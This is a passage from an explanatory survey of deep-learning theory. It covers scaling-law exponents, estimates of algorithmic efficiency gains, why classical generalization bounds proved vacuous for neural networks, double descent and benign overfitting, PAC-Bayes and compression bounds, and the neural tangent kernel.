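Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no "solid theoretical understanding" of any of their scaling laws. They compared them to the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature without tracking individual molecules, and hoped that someone would find a theory that explains them as statistical mechanics explains the gas law. Simon and colleagues similarly group scaling laws with the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm. No theory yet predicts the exponents in scaling laws across realistic settings.

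Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, have made the most direct attempt so far. They consider the case where data is the only limit. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^−b. A model can only learn a link that stands out from the random noise in its training text, and with D tokens the noise shrinks as D^−0.5. Setting the two equal shows that the model can make use of tokens up to a distance of about D^(1/(2b)). Seeing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict, and the remaining avoidable uncertainty falls as n^−g. Putting the two together, the avoidable loss should fall as

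D^(−g/(2b))

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, they measured g = 0.325 and b = 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. They then trained transformers on different amounts of each text, and the measured slopes matched the predictions within the margin of error over most of the range tested.

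This result is impressive but far from a general theory. There are too many possible contexts to measure g by counting, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the losses of trained models. Several kinds of model did give similar values. The derivation also assumes that a network quickly learns to use all the context within reach, which they expect to be false for shallow networks. They tested only two datasets, with useful contexts of a few tens of tokens, while the largest models train on trillions of tokens and read more than 100,000 at once. The theory does not cover the exponents for model size or compute.

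It is also unclear how much scaling laws depend on language. Many theories trace them to power laws in the data, such as the way word frequencies fall with rank. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers to predict random walks on a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links. Neither the network nor the walks contained any power laws, but the transformers' loss still followed one. Power laws in text may help set the exponents of scaling laws without being the reason scaling laws exist.

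Explaining what sets the exponents could be very useful in practice, because researchers might then find ways to increase them. A larger exponent helps more as the budget grows.

### Efficiency gains that grow with scale

A new method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same loss. If the old method needs 10²⁰ operations and the new one needs 5 × 10¹⁹, the gain is twofold. Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models in 2024 and estimated that the total gain between 2012 and 2023 was about 22,000-fold. Training compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude over roughly the same period, so scale contributed more even on this estimate, but the gain still seems large enough for new ideas to have contributed a lot.

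Gundlach and colleagues tried to find those ideas by experiment. In their ablations on a small transformer, most of the changes gave less than a twofold gain. The changes and the move to transformers from LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard in language modelling before 2017, gave a combined gain of 7.9-fold. The separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, so the improvements overlapped. Adding published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenizers brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

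The proposed explanation is that some gains grow with compute. Suppose two methods do equally well at some reference budget. As compute, C, increases, the excess loss (the part above the unavoidable minimum) falls as C^−0.05 with the old method and C^−0.06 with the new one. At a million times the reference budget, the old method has cut its excess loss to 10^(−0.05 × 6), or about half its value at the reference budget. The new method gets there with only 100,000 times the reference budget, since 10^(−0.06 × 5) is the same number, so the gain is tenfold. At a billion times the reference budget, the gain would be about 32-fold, without any further invention.

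The measured scaling exponents were 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers. A transformer with an older activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule had an exponent of 0.089. Most of the difference in exponent therefore came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach an excess loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

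Gundlach and colleagues extended these lines to about 1.3 × 10²² operations, which is where the trend for notable models stood in 2023. The largest runs were much bigger, and even Gopher had used about 44 times as much. For the budget on the trend line, they reconstructed a total gain of 3,360-fold:

| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers | 352× | 2.55 | 72% |
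| Kaplan's balance of size and data to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 0.57 | 16% |
| Other changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6× | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 3.53 | 100% |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Ordinary percentages don't work here because the gains multiply. Removing even the smallest of the three factors, the 2.6-fold gain from the other changes, would cut the total by 61%, to about 1,300-fold. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the shares add up to 100%.

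No theorem produced either of the two big items. The new balance between model size and training data came from hundreds of training runs. Part of the gain from it came from correcting an earlier mistake. The estimate of that gain assumes that developers followed Kaplan's advice before 2022, which is uncertain for many models.

The main weakness of this reconstruction is how far it extrapolates. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and the final budget was about 100,000 times larger than those of the LSTM experiments. Making the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger would change the total to 485-fold or 35,860-fold, even with the line held fixed at 10¹⁶ operations. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning LSTMs at scale than transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap. The finding that two changes account for most of the gain is more robust,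 as it held under all these variations.

Scale may matter even more than this. In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, Tillman (2026) points out that Gundlach and colleagues credited mixture of experts with a constant twofold gain. Other studies have found 7-fold and 20-fold gains at large budgets, and these gains keep growing as budgets increase.

Gains of this kind also make the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers becomes about 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but shows no progress when compared with ordinary transformers, because its gain over them stays constant at twofold.

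### Newer estimates and the role of data

Better data is probably the largest omission from this account. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a publicly known model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on many combinations of the two. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, since losses on different texts aren't comparable. At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in computation, and six years of better model recipes helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Much of the improvement in data came from filtering, such as training a classifier to pick out text that makes models better, which is again mostly trial and error.

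Those figures may not carry over to the largest models. Small models have little capacity, so poor text hurts them more. Tillman also cites work suggesting that filtering helps less as compute grows and can eventually make results worse.

Estimates based on released models are usually higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put many benchmarks on a common scale and estimated a sixfold gain per year, but it had too few suitable models to test whether the gains depended on scale. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is about tenfold per year. That figure includes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems.

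| Estimate | Basis | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | released models, pre-training | about 3× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | released models, benchmark scores | 6× (range 2× to 50×) |
| Patel and Han | experiments at up to 10¹⁹ operations | 1.57× |
| Epoch AI | one researcher's best guess, all training | 10× (range 2× to 50×) |

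These figures measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict, but nobody knows the rate to within a factor of several. Ho himself doubts that new algorithms explain the high estimates. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier, but the two designs are not that different. He suggests that better data and scale-dependent gains explain much of the rest. He also notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, so scale can't explain all of the progress.

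### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that can use more computation eventually outperform methods that build in human knowledge of a task. In chess and Go, programs that relied on large-scale search and learning overtook programs built around expert understanding, and he saw the same pattern in speech recognition and computer vision. The lesson is bitter because building in knowledge usually helps at first and is satisfying for the researcher.

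In language models, steady increases in compute lowered the loss for years, and the exact shape of the transformer hardly mattered. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at a budget of 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better algorithms may have made training only about 20 times more efficient, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over ten years. They reconstruct a much larger gain for 2023, but most of it appeared only because budgets grew.

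LSTMs also improve predictably with compute, so it goes too far to say that scale helped only after the right architecture existed, though this is the best objection to crediting scale. With the measured exponents, a million times more compute would cut an LSTM's excess loss to about 40% of its starting value and a modern transformer's to about 28%. Counting operations understates the transformer's advantage, because recurrent networks work through a text in order, and developers would have struggled to use a 2023 budget on an LSTM in a reasonable time. Kaplan and colleagues also found that LSTMs matched transformers on tokens early in a passage but fell behind on later ones.

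Patel and Han make a similar point about model research in general. As training runs grow, gradients explode or vanish, memory runs out and training becomes too slow. They argue that better model designs were valuable mainly because they made larger amounts of compute usable, a benefit that a compute-equivalent gain measured at a small budget doesn't capture.

Sutton could accept most of this, because his essay recommends methods that scale and the transformer is one of them. But the objection shows that the essay doesn't explain how to recognise such a method in advance, which is the hard part. Small experiments are an unreliable guide. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale, and the reverse can happen too.

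Tillman argues that more compute makes good ideas easier to spot. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one might have beaten an LSTM by a factor of 100, which would have been hard to miss. In Gundlach and colleagues' smallest experiments, the transformer's advantage was small enough for careless tuning to hide.

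## Why could generalization theory not predict how networks perform?

Scaling laws predict a large model's loss from measurements on smaller ones. Theorists had hoped for something stronger, a proof of how well a model would do on new data, based only on its training. Statistical learning theory had offered such proofs since Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis's work in 1971, and they are informative for simple models. For neural networks, they gave upper bounds on the error rate of several hundred percent, which are uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100 percent.

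### How a classical bound works

Suppose someone writes down an image classifier before looking at any data, then tests it on n examples drawn at random from the same source as all future ones. Its error rate on the sample should be close to its true error rate, for the same reason that a poll of n voters is close to the election result. By a theorem known as Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ the two differ by at most

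√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this is 0.6 percentage points.

Training breaks the argument because it picks the model after looking at the data. With many candidates, some will do well on the sample by luck, and training favours whatever does well. The standard fix is a guarantee that holds for every candidate at once, which theorists call uniform convergence. The set of candidates is the hypothesis class. If it contains M models, the chance that at least one of them has a misleading error rate is at most M times the chance for a single model. The limit then becomes

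√((ln M + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

A million candidates raise it only to 1.3 points, because M enters through its logarithm.

A network has infinitely many possible weight settings, so theorists replace ln M with a measure of how flexible the class is, called its capacity. The best-known measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of points for which the class can produce every possible pattern of two labels. Straight lines can separate three points in a plane in all eight ways, as long as the points aren't in a row, but no set of four points can be separated in every way, so the VC dimension of straight lines is 3. The gap between training error and true error is then at most of order √(capacity/n), and a guarantee that holds for every possible data source exists only if the VC dimension is finite. Capacity needn't follow the number of parameters. For example, the curves sin(αx) have one parameter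 and an infinite VC dimension (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, 2026).

Rademacher complexity measures capacity on the actual training inputs. Give each input xᵢ a random label σᵢ of +1 or −1, find the model h in the class that agrees best with these labels, and average over many random labellings:

average over σ of [ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) ]

The result is 1 if the class can match any labelling, and close to 0 if it can do little better than chance.

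CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, has 50,000 training images. If we use parameter count as a rough stand-in for capacity, the bound on the gap between training and test error for a network with 1,649,402 parameters is about √(1,649,402/50,000), or 5.7. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning it is true but rules nothing out. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 165 million images. If anything, this calculation understates the bound, since Zhao notes that worst-case VC bounds for networks grow at least as fast as the parameter count. A real network of this size classifies 86% to 89% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly.

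Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that designers of learning algorithms didn't use these formulas directly. Designers instead followed the theory's general advice to keep the class of models simple or add a penalty for complexity. One standard textbook warned that a model with zero training error would typically generalize poorly. This advice proved unreliable for neural networks.

### The random-label experiment

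The theory might still have worked if training only ever reached a small, simple part of the enormous class of functions a network can represent. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this by replacing the label of every training image with a random one. This left no pattern to learn, so a network could lower its training error only by memorizing the labels.

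| Network and data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception network, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception network, CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Zhang and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet with random labels, and it memorized them for more than a million images in 1,000 categories. They used the same hyperparameters as for the true labels, and training took only modestly longer. On CIFAR-10, networks also fitted images of random noise.

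With random labels on CIFAR-10, the training error was 0 and the test error was 0.90, so a valid bound on the gap between them must be at least 0.90 for that run. Any bound calculated from the architecture, the images and the training procedure, without the labels, must be just as large for the true labels, where the gap was only 0.14. This rules out the VC dimension, the Rademacher complexity of the whole function class and uniform stability as explanations for the small gap. Uniform stability is a worst-case measure of how much replacing one training example can change what an algorithm learns.

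Regularization, which covers techniques that discourage overfitting, doesn't explain why the networks generalize either. The ImageNet network still fitted 91% of the random labels when trained with dropout and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). With true labels, regularization helped the small Inception network, but the network generalized well without it, scoring 85.75% on new images compared with 89.05% when it used weight decay and randomly cropped training images.

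This experiment does not rule out bounds that use the labels or the trained weights. The size of the weights was a natural quantity to try in such a bound. In the earlier example with the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the input (1, 1) and the output 3, the error always has the same slope with respect to both weights. Gradient descent starting from (0, 0) therefore arrives at (1.5, 1.5), the smallest of all the perfect solutions. The same holds for linear models in general when training starts from zero, so training favors small weights even though nobody designed it to. But Zhang and colleagues also found that small weights are a poor guide to accuracy. Preprocessing the images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, cut a linear method's test error from 1.2% to 0.6%, while the size of its solution rose from about 220 to 390.

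### Bounds that use the trained weights

Over the next few years, theorists derived many bounds from the weights that training actually produced. Leaving out factors for depth, width and the size of the inputs, a typical one looks like this:

gap ≤ (product of the layers' spectral norms × distance from the initial weights) / (margin × √n)

A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and the margin is how far the correct category's score exceeds the next highest.

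Such bounds were usually vacuous, but they might still have fallen as test error fell. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) tested this by training five-layer networks on different amounts of MNIST data. The test error fell roughly as n^−0.43, where n is the number of training examples. Two leading bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68, because the weights grew with the amount of data and this more than cancelled the √n in the bounds' denominators. With 16 times the data, the error would fall by about 70%, while the bounds would become more than six times larger. These networks were trained on one example at a time, and the bounds tracked test error better with larger batches.

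Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that in some cases no uniform convergence bound can give a useful guarantee. In their simplest case, each input consists of a short signal that reveals the label y, which is +1 or −1, and noise, a list of D random numbers unrelated to the label. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step on n training examples. Its weights for the signal line up with the signal, while its weights for the noise are the sum of the examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by that example's label.

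At the chosen scale, the signal adds 4y to the classifier's output for every input. On a training example, the noise adds about 32y more, because the weights contain a copy of that example's noise. A new example's noise is unrelated to the noise in the weights, and if D is 1,000 times n, it typically changes the output by only about 1, so the classifier gets nearly all new examples right. But reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set, while keeping the signals and labels the same, changes the outputs to about 4y − 32y = −28y, so the classifier gets every one of these examples wrong.

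Noise is as likely as its mirror image, so the reversed dataset was as likely to be drawn as the original. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a small share of unlucky datasets, say 5%, but on all the others it must cover the gap between every candidate model's error on the dataset and its true error. Reversed datasets are as common as originals, so the excluded 5% can't contain all of them. For some training set, then, neither the original nor its reversal is excluded. The classifier trained on the original has a true error near 0 but an error of 100% on the reversal, so the bound has to be close to 1.

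Researchers usually tighten a bound by taking the data and the algorithm into account and excluding models that training would never produce. Nagarajan and Kolter excluded every classifier except those that this training procedure produces from this kind of data. All the remaining classifiers had a tiny true error, but the bound was still close to 1, so even knowing exactly which classifiers gradient descent produces would not help. They showed that standard PAC-Bayes bounds, a family discussed below, have the same problem here.

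The linear example is artificial, but Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a neural network with 100,000 hidden units. The network learned to tell apart points on two spheres of slightly different radius, and its test error fell steadily as the training set grew. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all the moved points. This doesn't prove that uniform convergence fails for ordinary image classifiers, and they accept that it might work when training includes explicit regularization. It might also work for a modified version of the network. Setting the noise weights to zero in the linear example leaves a classifier with very few parameters and a good bound, but the bound applies to this classifier and not the original.

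### Ranking networks

A bound of 570% would still be useful if it were reliably lower for the better of two networks. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested about 40 measures this way, some from bounds and others from experiments. They trained a CIFAR-10 network for each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations of seven hyperparameters with three values each, and more than 10,000 networks in total, including repeats and a second dataset. They stopped training each network at the same training loss, because otherwise the loss itself would have indicated which networks were better.

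They scored each measure by rank correlation. A score of 1 means the measure orders every pair of networks correctly, 0 means it does no better than chance, and −1 means it orders every pair incorrectly.

| Measure | Rank correlation with the generalization gap |
|---|---|
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 |
| Distance from the initial weights | −0.26 |
| VC dimension | −0.25 |
| Size of the weights | 0.07 |
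| A PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 |
| Variance of the gradients at the end of training | 0.31 |
| Path norm (based on products of weights along paths through the network) | 0.37 |
| Sharpness relative to the size of the weights | 0.48 |

The spectral-norm bound ordered only about 23% of pairs correctly, which is worse than random guessing. The VC dimension failed because deeper networks have more capacity but had smaller generalization gaps. The most successful measure ordered about 74% of pairs correctly. It was based on sharpness, which is high if small changes to the weights quickly raise the training error.

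Even a positive score can come from tracking a single hyperparameter. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that depended only on a network's depth, and was otherwise random, would score 0.36, nearly as much as the path norm. They therefore also compared networks that differed in only one hyperparameter. On this stricter test, relative sharpness averaged 0.52 over the seven hyperparameters and the path norm 0.31. They also scored practitioners' rules of thumb, such as that more dropout gives a smaller gap. Using the appropriate rule for each hyperparameter gives an average of 0.59, slightly better than relative sharpness, the best measure.

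Averages can also hide complete failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 of these measures and found that each always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one setting. Zhang and Louis (2025), whose paper *Position* calls many such measures fragile, changed the optimizer for a network that classified pictures of clothing. With small training sets, this cut the path norm from about 100,000 to about 0.1, though the test error barely changed. Lowering the new optimizer's learning rate tenfold raised the path norm back to 100,000 or more.

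This fragility arises partly because many networks contain normalization layers. Ioffe and Szegedy had noted that doubling a layer's weights then leaves its normalized output unchanged. Zhang and Louis used this to make the weights enormous without changing any prediction, which also made measures based on the size of the weights enormous.

A more basic practical weakness of these measures is that researchers can calculate them only after training a network, when testing it on held-out data is easy and measures its performance directly. A measure can still be useful if training can optimize it. Sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, typically improves accuracy and is probably the clearest practical product of this research. The idea came as much from experiment as from theory, since interest in sharpness revived when researchers noticed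 that training with large batches led to sharper solutions and worse test error.

### Double descent and benign overfitting

In the classical picture, test error is a U-shaped function of model size, because small models miss real patterns and large ones fit noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues extended the curve past the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can first fit its training data perfectly. Test error rose towards the threshold, as expected, but then fell again as the models grew, sometimes below its earlier minimum. This shape is known as double descent.

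A small linear model shows how adding a parameter can reduce error on new examples. Suppose the correct output is always 0, but the single training example has a wrong output of 1. If the model has one feature, and its value in the training example is 0.1, a perfect fit needs a weight of 10. For a new example where the feature is 1, the prediction is wrong by 10. Suppose the model also has an irrelevant second feature, whose value in the training example is 1. Many pairs of weights now fit perfectly, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the smallest, about (0.10, 0.99). If each feature is 1 or −1 in a new example, the prediction is wrong by at most 1.1. With one feature, the model was at the threshold, where it had just enough parameters to fit the training data, and the only weight that fit the wrong output was large. The second feature let the model fit the same output with much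 smaller weights.

Fitting noise without much harm to predictions is called benign overfitting, and it limits how small a bound on the gap between training error and true error can be. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, no classifier can have a true error below 10%. A network that fits its training data perfectly has a training error of 0, so its gap is at least 10 points however much data it has. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that a bound on the gap for such a network can never get below the noise level, even if the network is nearly as good as any classifier could be. Peter Bartlett and colleagues analysed linear cases in which the learned function is the sum of a smooth part, which makes the predictions, and narrow spikes, which fit the noise. The linear classifier of Nagarajan and Kolter has the same structure.

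*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces double descent back at least to work by Manfred Opper and colleagues in 1989, before it attracted wide attention. That attention came too late to change how people chose the size of their networks. Belkin and colleagues themselves described it as best practice to use networks large enough to reach zero training loss easily.

The question matters less than it used to for pre-training language models. Chinchilla was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so it wasn't overparameterized in the usual sense. If a model trains on each passage only once, its loss on a passage just before learning from it is a measurement on new data, which leaves little gap between training and test loss to bound. Developers need to know how low the loss will go, and they can predict that with a scaling law but not with a bound on the gap.

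### Bounds that are not vacuous

The million-candidate bound treats all models equally, but it doesn't have to. Before looking at any data, a theorist can give each possible model a share of the allowed failure probability, with larger shares for models that have shorter descriptions. If a model takes a given number of bits to write down in a code fixed in advance, the bound is roughly

true error ≤ training error + √((bits × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

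The number of models in the class no longer appears in the bound, so a network can have any number of parameters as long as the trained version compresses well.

The compression has to be extreme. With 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, the compressed network can take up at most about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes, if the second term is to be no more than 0.1. Uncompressed, the network with 1,649,402 parameters takes up 6.6 megabytes at the standard 32 bits per parameter.

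PAC-Bayes bounds make this easier by covering a distribution of similar networks. If a network works equally well after random noise is added to its weights, the weights can be specified less precisely, which takes fewer bits. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy adjusted the distribution to make the bound as small as possible, and got non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples. According to Wilson, their bounds were informative for real MNIST labels and vacuous for random ones, a distinction the classical bounds fail to make. In 2022 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues bounded the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters at 16.6%, with 95% confidence.

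This is a success after decades of bounds above 100%, but an engineer can get a better guarantee from a test set. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images that are not used in training, so Hoeffding's inequality, the first step in the classical argument, applies directly to the trained network. It guarantees with 95% confidence that the true error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the error measured on those images.

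Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) later gave bounds for language models with up to nearly a billion parameters in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, and found that larger models compressed better and had better bounds. But the models were compressed so severely that they wrote poor text, as Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024) acknowledged in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*. The 2024 paper counted tokens instead of whole documents as data points. This made n far larger and allowed gentler compression, so the bounds extended to LLaMA2-70B, a model that people used in practice.

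*Requential Coding* (2026) describes a compression method that gives bounds on test loss for models trained on one pass through 2 billion tokens. As the models get larger, the bounds improve in step with the true test loss. When model size and data grow in the compute-optimal way, the compressed size also grows more slowly than the number of parameters. This slower growth helps to explain why lower training loss has kept carrying over to new text as models were scaled up. But developers had already been scaling up for years because the measured losses kept falling.

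Two other papers extend the approach to new uses. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers the later stage of training, when models learn from answers that a program can check. Its method compresses only the change this stage makes to the pre-trained model. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) covers models that grade other models' outputs. Its bound needs no held-out data, which could help where labelled examples are scarce. Both papers give guarantees for a model that has already been trained. Progress has been slower on bounds based on the weights. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) still dealt with networks that have a single hidden layer.

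A tight bound may also fail to explain why a network generalizes. Zhang and Louis analyzed the 2022 compression bounds and found that much of the total came from the compressed network's training error, which was large even though the original network's was close to zero. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the complexity term hardly changed as the training set grew. They argue that such a bound may reflect the compression scheme more than the reasons the original network generalizes.

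They had better results with a different PAC-Bayes bound, based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data. This bound ranked datasets by difficulty and tracked how error falls as data grows. But they calculated the probability using an approximation for very wide networks, so the bound does not account for the optimizer or feature learning (changes in how a network represents its inputs during training).

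### Was there ever a mystery?

Wilson argues that networks' performance puzzled theorists because they relied on the wrong part of generalization theory. They used VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, which penalize a model for everything it could have learned. Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds, which rest on decades-old ideas, penalize a model only for what it did learn. Wilson says that to generalize well, a model should be flexible enough to fit anything but biased toward simple solutions among those that fit.

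He shows that this doesn't require a neural network. A polynomial of order 150 has far more freedom than a small dataset can pin down, but suppose the training loss includes the penalty

Σ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. High powers are then expensive, so the polynomial fits simple data with a simple curve and uses its high powers only when it has to. It can also fit pure noise perfectly. Gaussian processes, an older statistical method, reproduce the results for CIFAR-10 with partly random labels.

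This is a convincing reply to the claim that benign overfitting contradicts all existing theory, but a less convincing explanation of why networks generalize. The compression bound guarantees a small error if training finds a network that fits the data and compresses well, but it doesn't predict when that will happen. Wilson points to evidence that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns and that real-world data tends to contain them, but he says it's an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger bias. One suggestion is that simple solutions take up far more of the space of possible weights than complex ones. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until a network fit its training data, and it generalized about as well as one trained in the usual way.

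Sterkenburg and colleagues go further, arguing that whether a model counts as simple depends on the code used to describe it. A model with a short description in one code can have a long one in another. The bound is tight only if the code suits the data. That is an assumption about the world, which the theorem doesn't supply, and much of the explanation rests on it. They don't claim the assumption is false, and the success of compression bounds on real data is decent evidence that it is often true. But this evidence comes from networks that people had already trained.

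Wilson describes his account as a prescription for building general-purpose learners, and part of it was available by 1995. He quotes David MacKay, who wrote that year that Bayesian statisticians commonly fitted models with more parameters than data points. Anyone who took this seriously had a good reason to ignore the textbook warnings about large networks. The prescription is much less help in choosing between designs, because the polynomial, the Gaussian process and the transformer all satisfy it. Wilson thinks neural networks are distinctive mainly because they learn their own representation of the data, and he says it isn't entirely clear why they do this so efficiently.

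## What has the theory of very wide networks given practice?

A unit in a layer of width n adds up about n terms. When n is large, the total behaves predictably even if nobody knows the individual terms. This makes wide networks easier to analyse than narrow ones. Engineers have got practical advice from this analysis, which they rarely got from generalization bounds. The earliest advice was about how large to make the random initial weights.

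### Initial weights

Suppose a unit computes y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where the weights are independent random numbers with mean 0. Positive and negative terms partly cancel, and

variance of y = n × (variance of a weight) × (average of x²)

If each neuron has n = 1,000 inputs and the weights have variance 1, the signal's variance grows 1,000-fold at every layer, so its typical size grows about 32-fold (√1,000). After ten layers the signal is 10¹⁵ times too large. If the weights are too small, the signal shrinks just as quickly. Its size stays steady only if the weights have variance 1/n, a rule that Simon and colleagues trace to 1998 work by LeCun and others.

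The 1/n rule assumes that each layer passes its totals on unchanged. ReLU sets about half of them to zero, which halves the average of x², so the growth in the example would be about 22-fold. He, Zhang and colleagues therefore set the variance to 2/n in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015).

A missing factor of two in the variance hardly matters in a shallow network, but over 30 layers it makes the signal about 33,000 times too weak. When He and colleagues trained a 30-layer image network, it didn't learn with the older variance but did learn with the new one. With 22 layers both versions worked, and with 14 the errors were nearly the same (33.82% and 33.90%). Even with the new variance, the 30-layer network had a higher error (38.56%) than the 14-layer one. The rule made very deep networks trainable, but the extra depth only became useful with residual connections, which arrived later that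 year.

The derivation also explained a known training problem. The initial weights in image networks often had a standard deviation of 0.01 in every layer, and networks with more than about eight convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small set of weights all over an image) were hard to train. The team behind VGG, a well-known image network, worked around this by training a shallower network first and using its weights to start a deeper one. For one VGG model with ten convolutional layers, He and colleagues calculated that the right standard deviation ran from 0.059 in the narrowest layers to 0.021 in the widest. Using 0.01 everywhere shrank the gradients about 17,000-fold as they passed back through the network. The derivation deserves credit because tuning one number for the whole network would not have revealed that different layers needed different numbers. Batch normalization,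 from the same year, made networks less sensitive to this choice.

### The neural tangent kernel

The variance rule describes a network only before training. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) shows what happens during training if the hidden layers are infinitely wide.

A tiny network with no activation function shows the main idea:

f(x) = s × (v₁u₁ + … + vₙuₙ) × x

The u's are the first layer's weights, the v's are the second layer's, and s is a fixed scaling factor. If all the weights start with variance 1, setting s = 1/√n keeps the size of the output steady as the width n grows. Suppose training has to raise the output for x = 1 by 1. Gradient descent changes each vᵢ in proportion to uᵢ, and each uᵢ in proportion to vᵢ. Adding uᵢ/(2√n) to vᵢ and vᵢ/(2√n) to uᵢ is enough. At a width of 10,000, the weights move by about 0.5% of their typical size, but the output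 rises by 1 because 20,000 tiny changes all raise it.

When the weights barely move, the slopes barely change either, so a straight-line approximation stays accurate throughout training:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Σ (slope of f(x) for parameter p) × (change in p)

Here θ₀ is the list of initial weights. The network is now linear in its parameters, though it can still be a complicated function of x. Its training depends on the neural tangent kernel,

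K(x, x′) = Σ (slope of f(x) for parameter p) × (slope of f(x′) for parameter p)

which measures how much a training step on the example x′ changes the output for x. In an ordinary network K changes as training goes on. Jacot and colleagues proved that, as the width goes to infinity, K approaches a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights, and that it stays the same during training.

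With a fixed kernel, squared error and very small steps, the training equations can be solved exactly. The error splits into separate patterns, and pattern i shrinks as e^(−λᵢt), where t is training time and λᵢ is a number calculated from the kernel and the data. At t = 5, less than 1% of a pattern with λ = 1 is left, compared with 95% of a pattern with λ = 0.01. Jacot and colleagues took this as a theoretical reason for stopping training early, before the network fits the slow patterns, which may be mostly noise. If no λ is zero, the training error goes to zero, so in this special case gradient descent provably avoids getting stuck in poor local minima, which had been a long-standing worry.

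Simon and colleagues describe how the kernel also accurately predicts the test error of linearized networks once the structure of the data is known, and how these networks reproduce double descent and power-law scaling. The kernel also connects a network's architecture to the kinds of function it learns most easily. There is some evidence that fine-tuning, the further training of a trained language model on a narrower task, is close to linear.

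Linearization describes most other training poorly because it leaves out feature learning. In the tiny network, hidden unit i outputs uᵢx, which changes during training by about 0.5% at a width of 10,000 and by 0.05% at a million. In the limit, each hidden unit responds to an input just as it did when its weights were random. Simon and colleagues note that, as a result, linearized networks often need far more examples than real ones.

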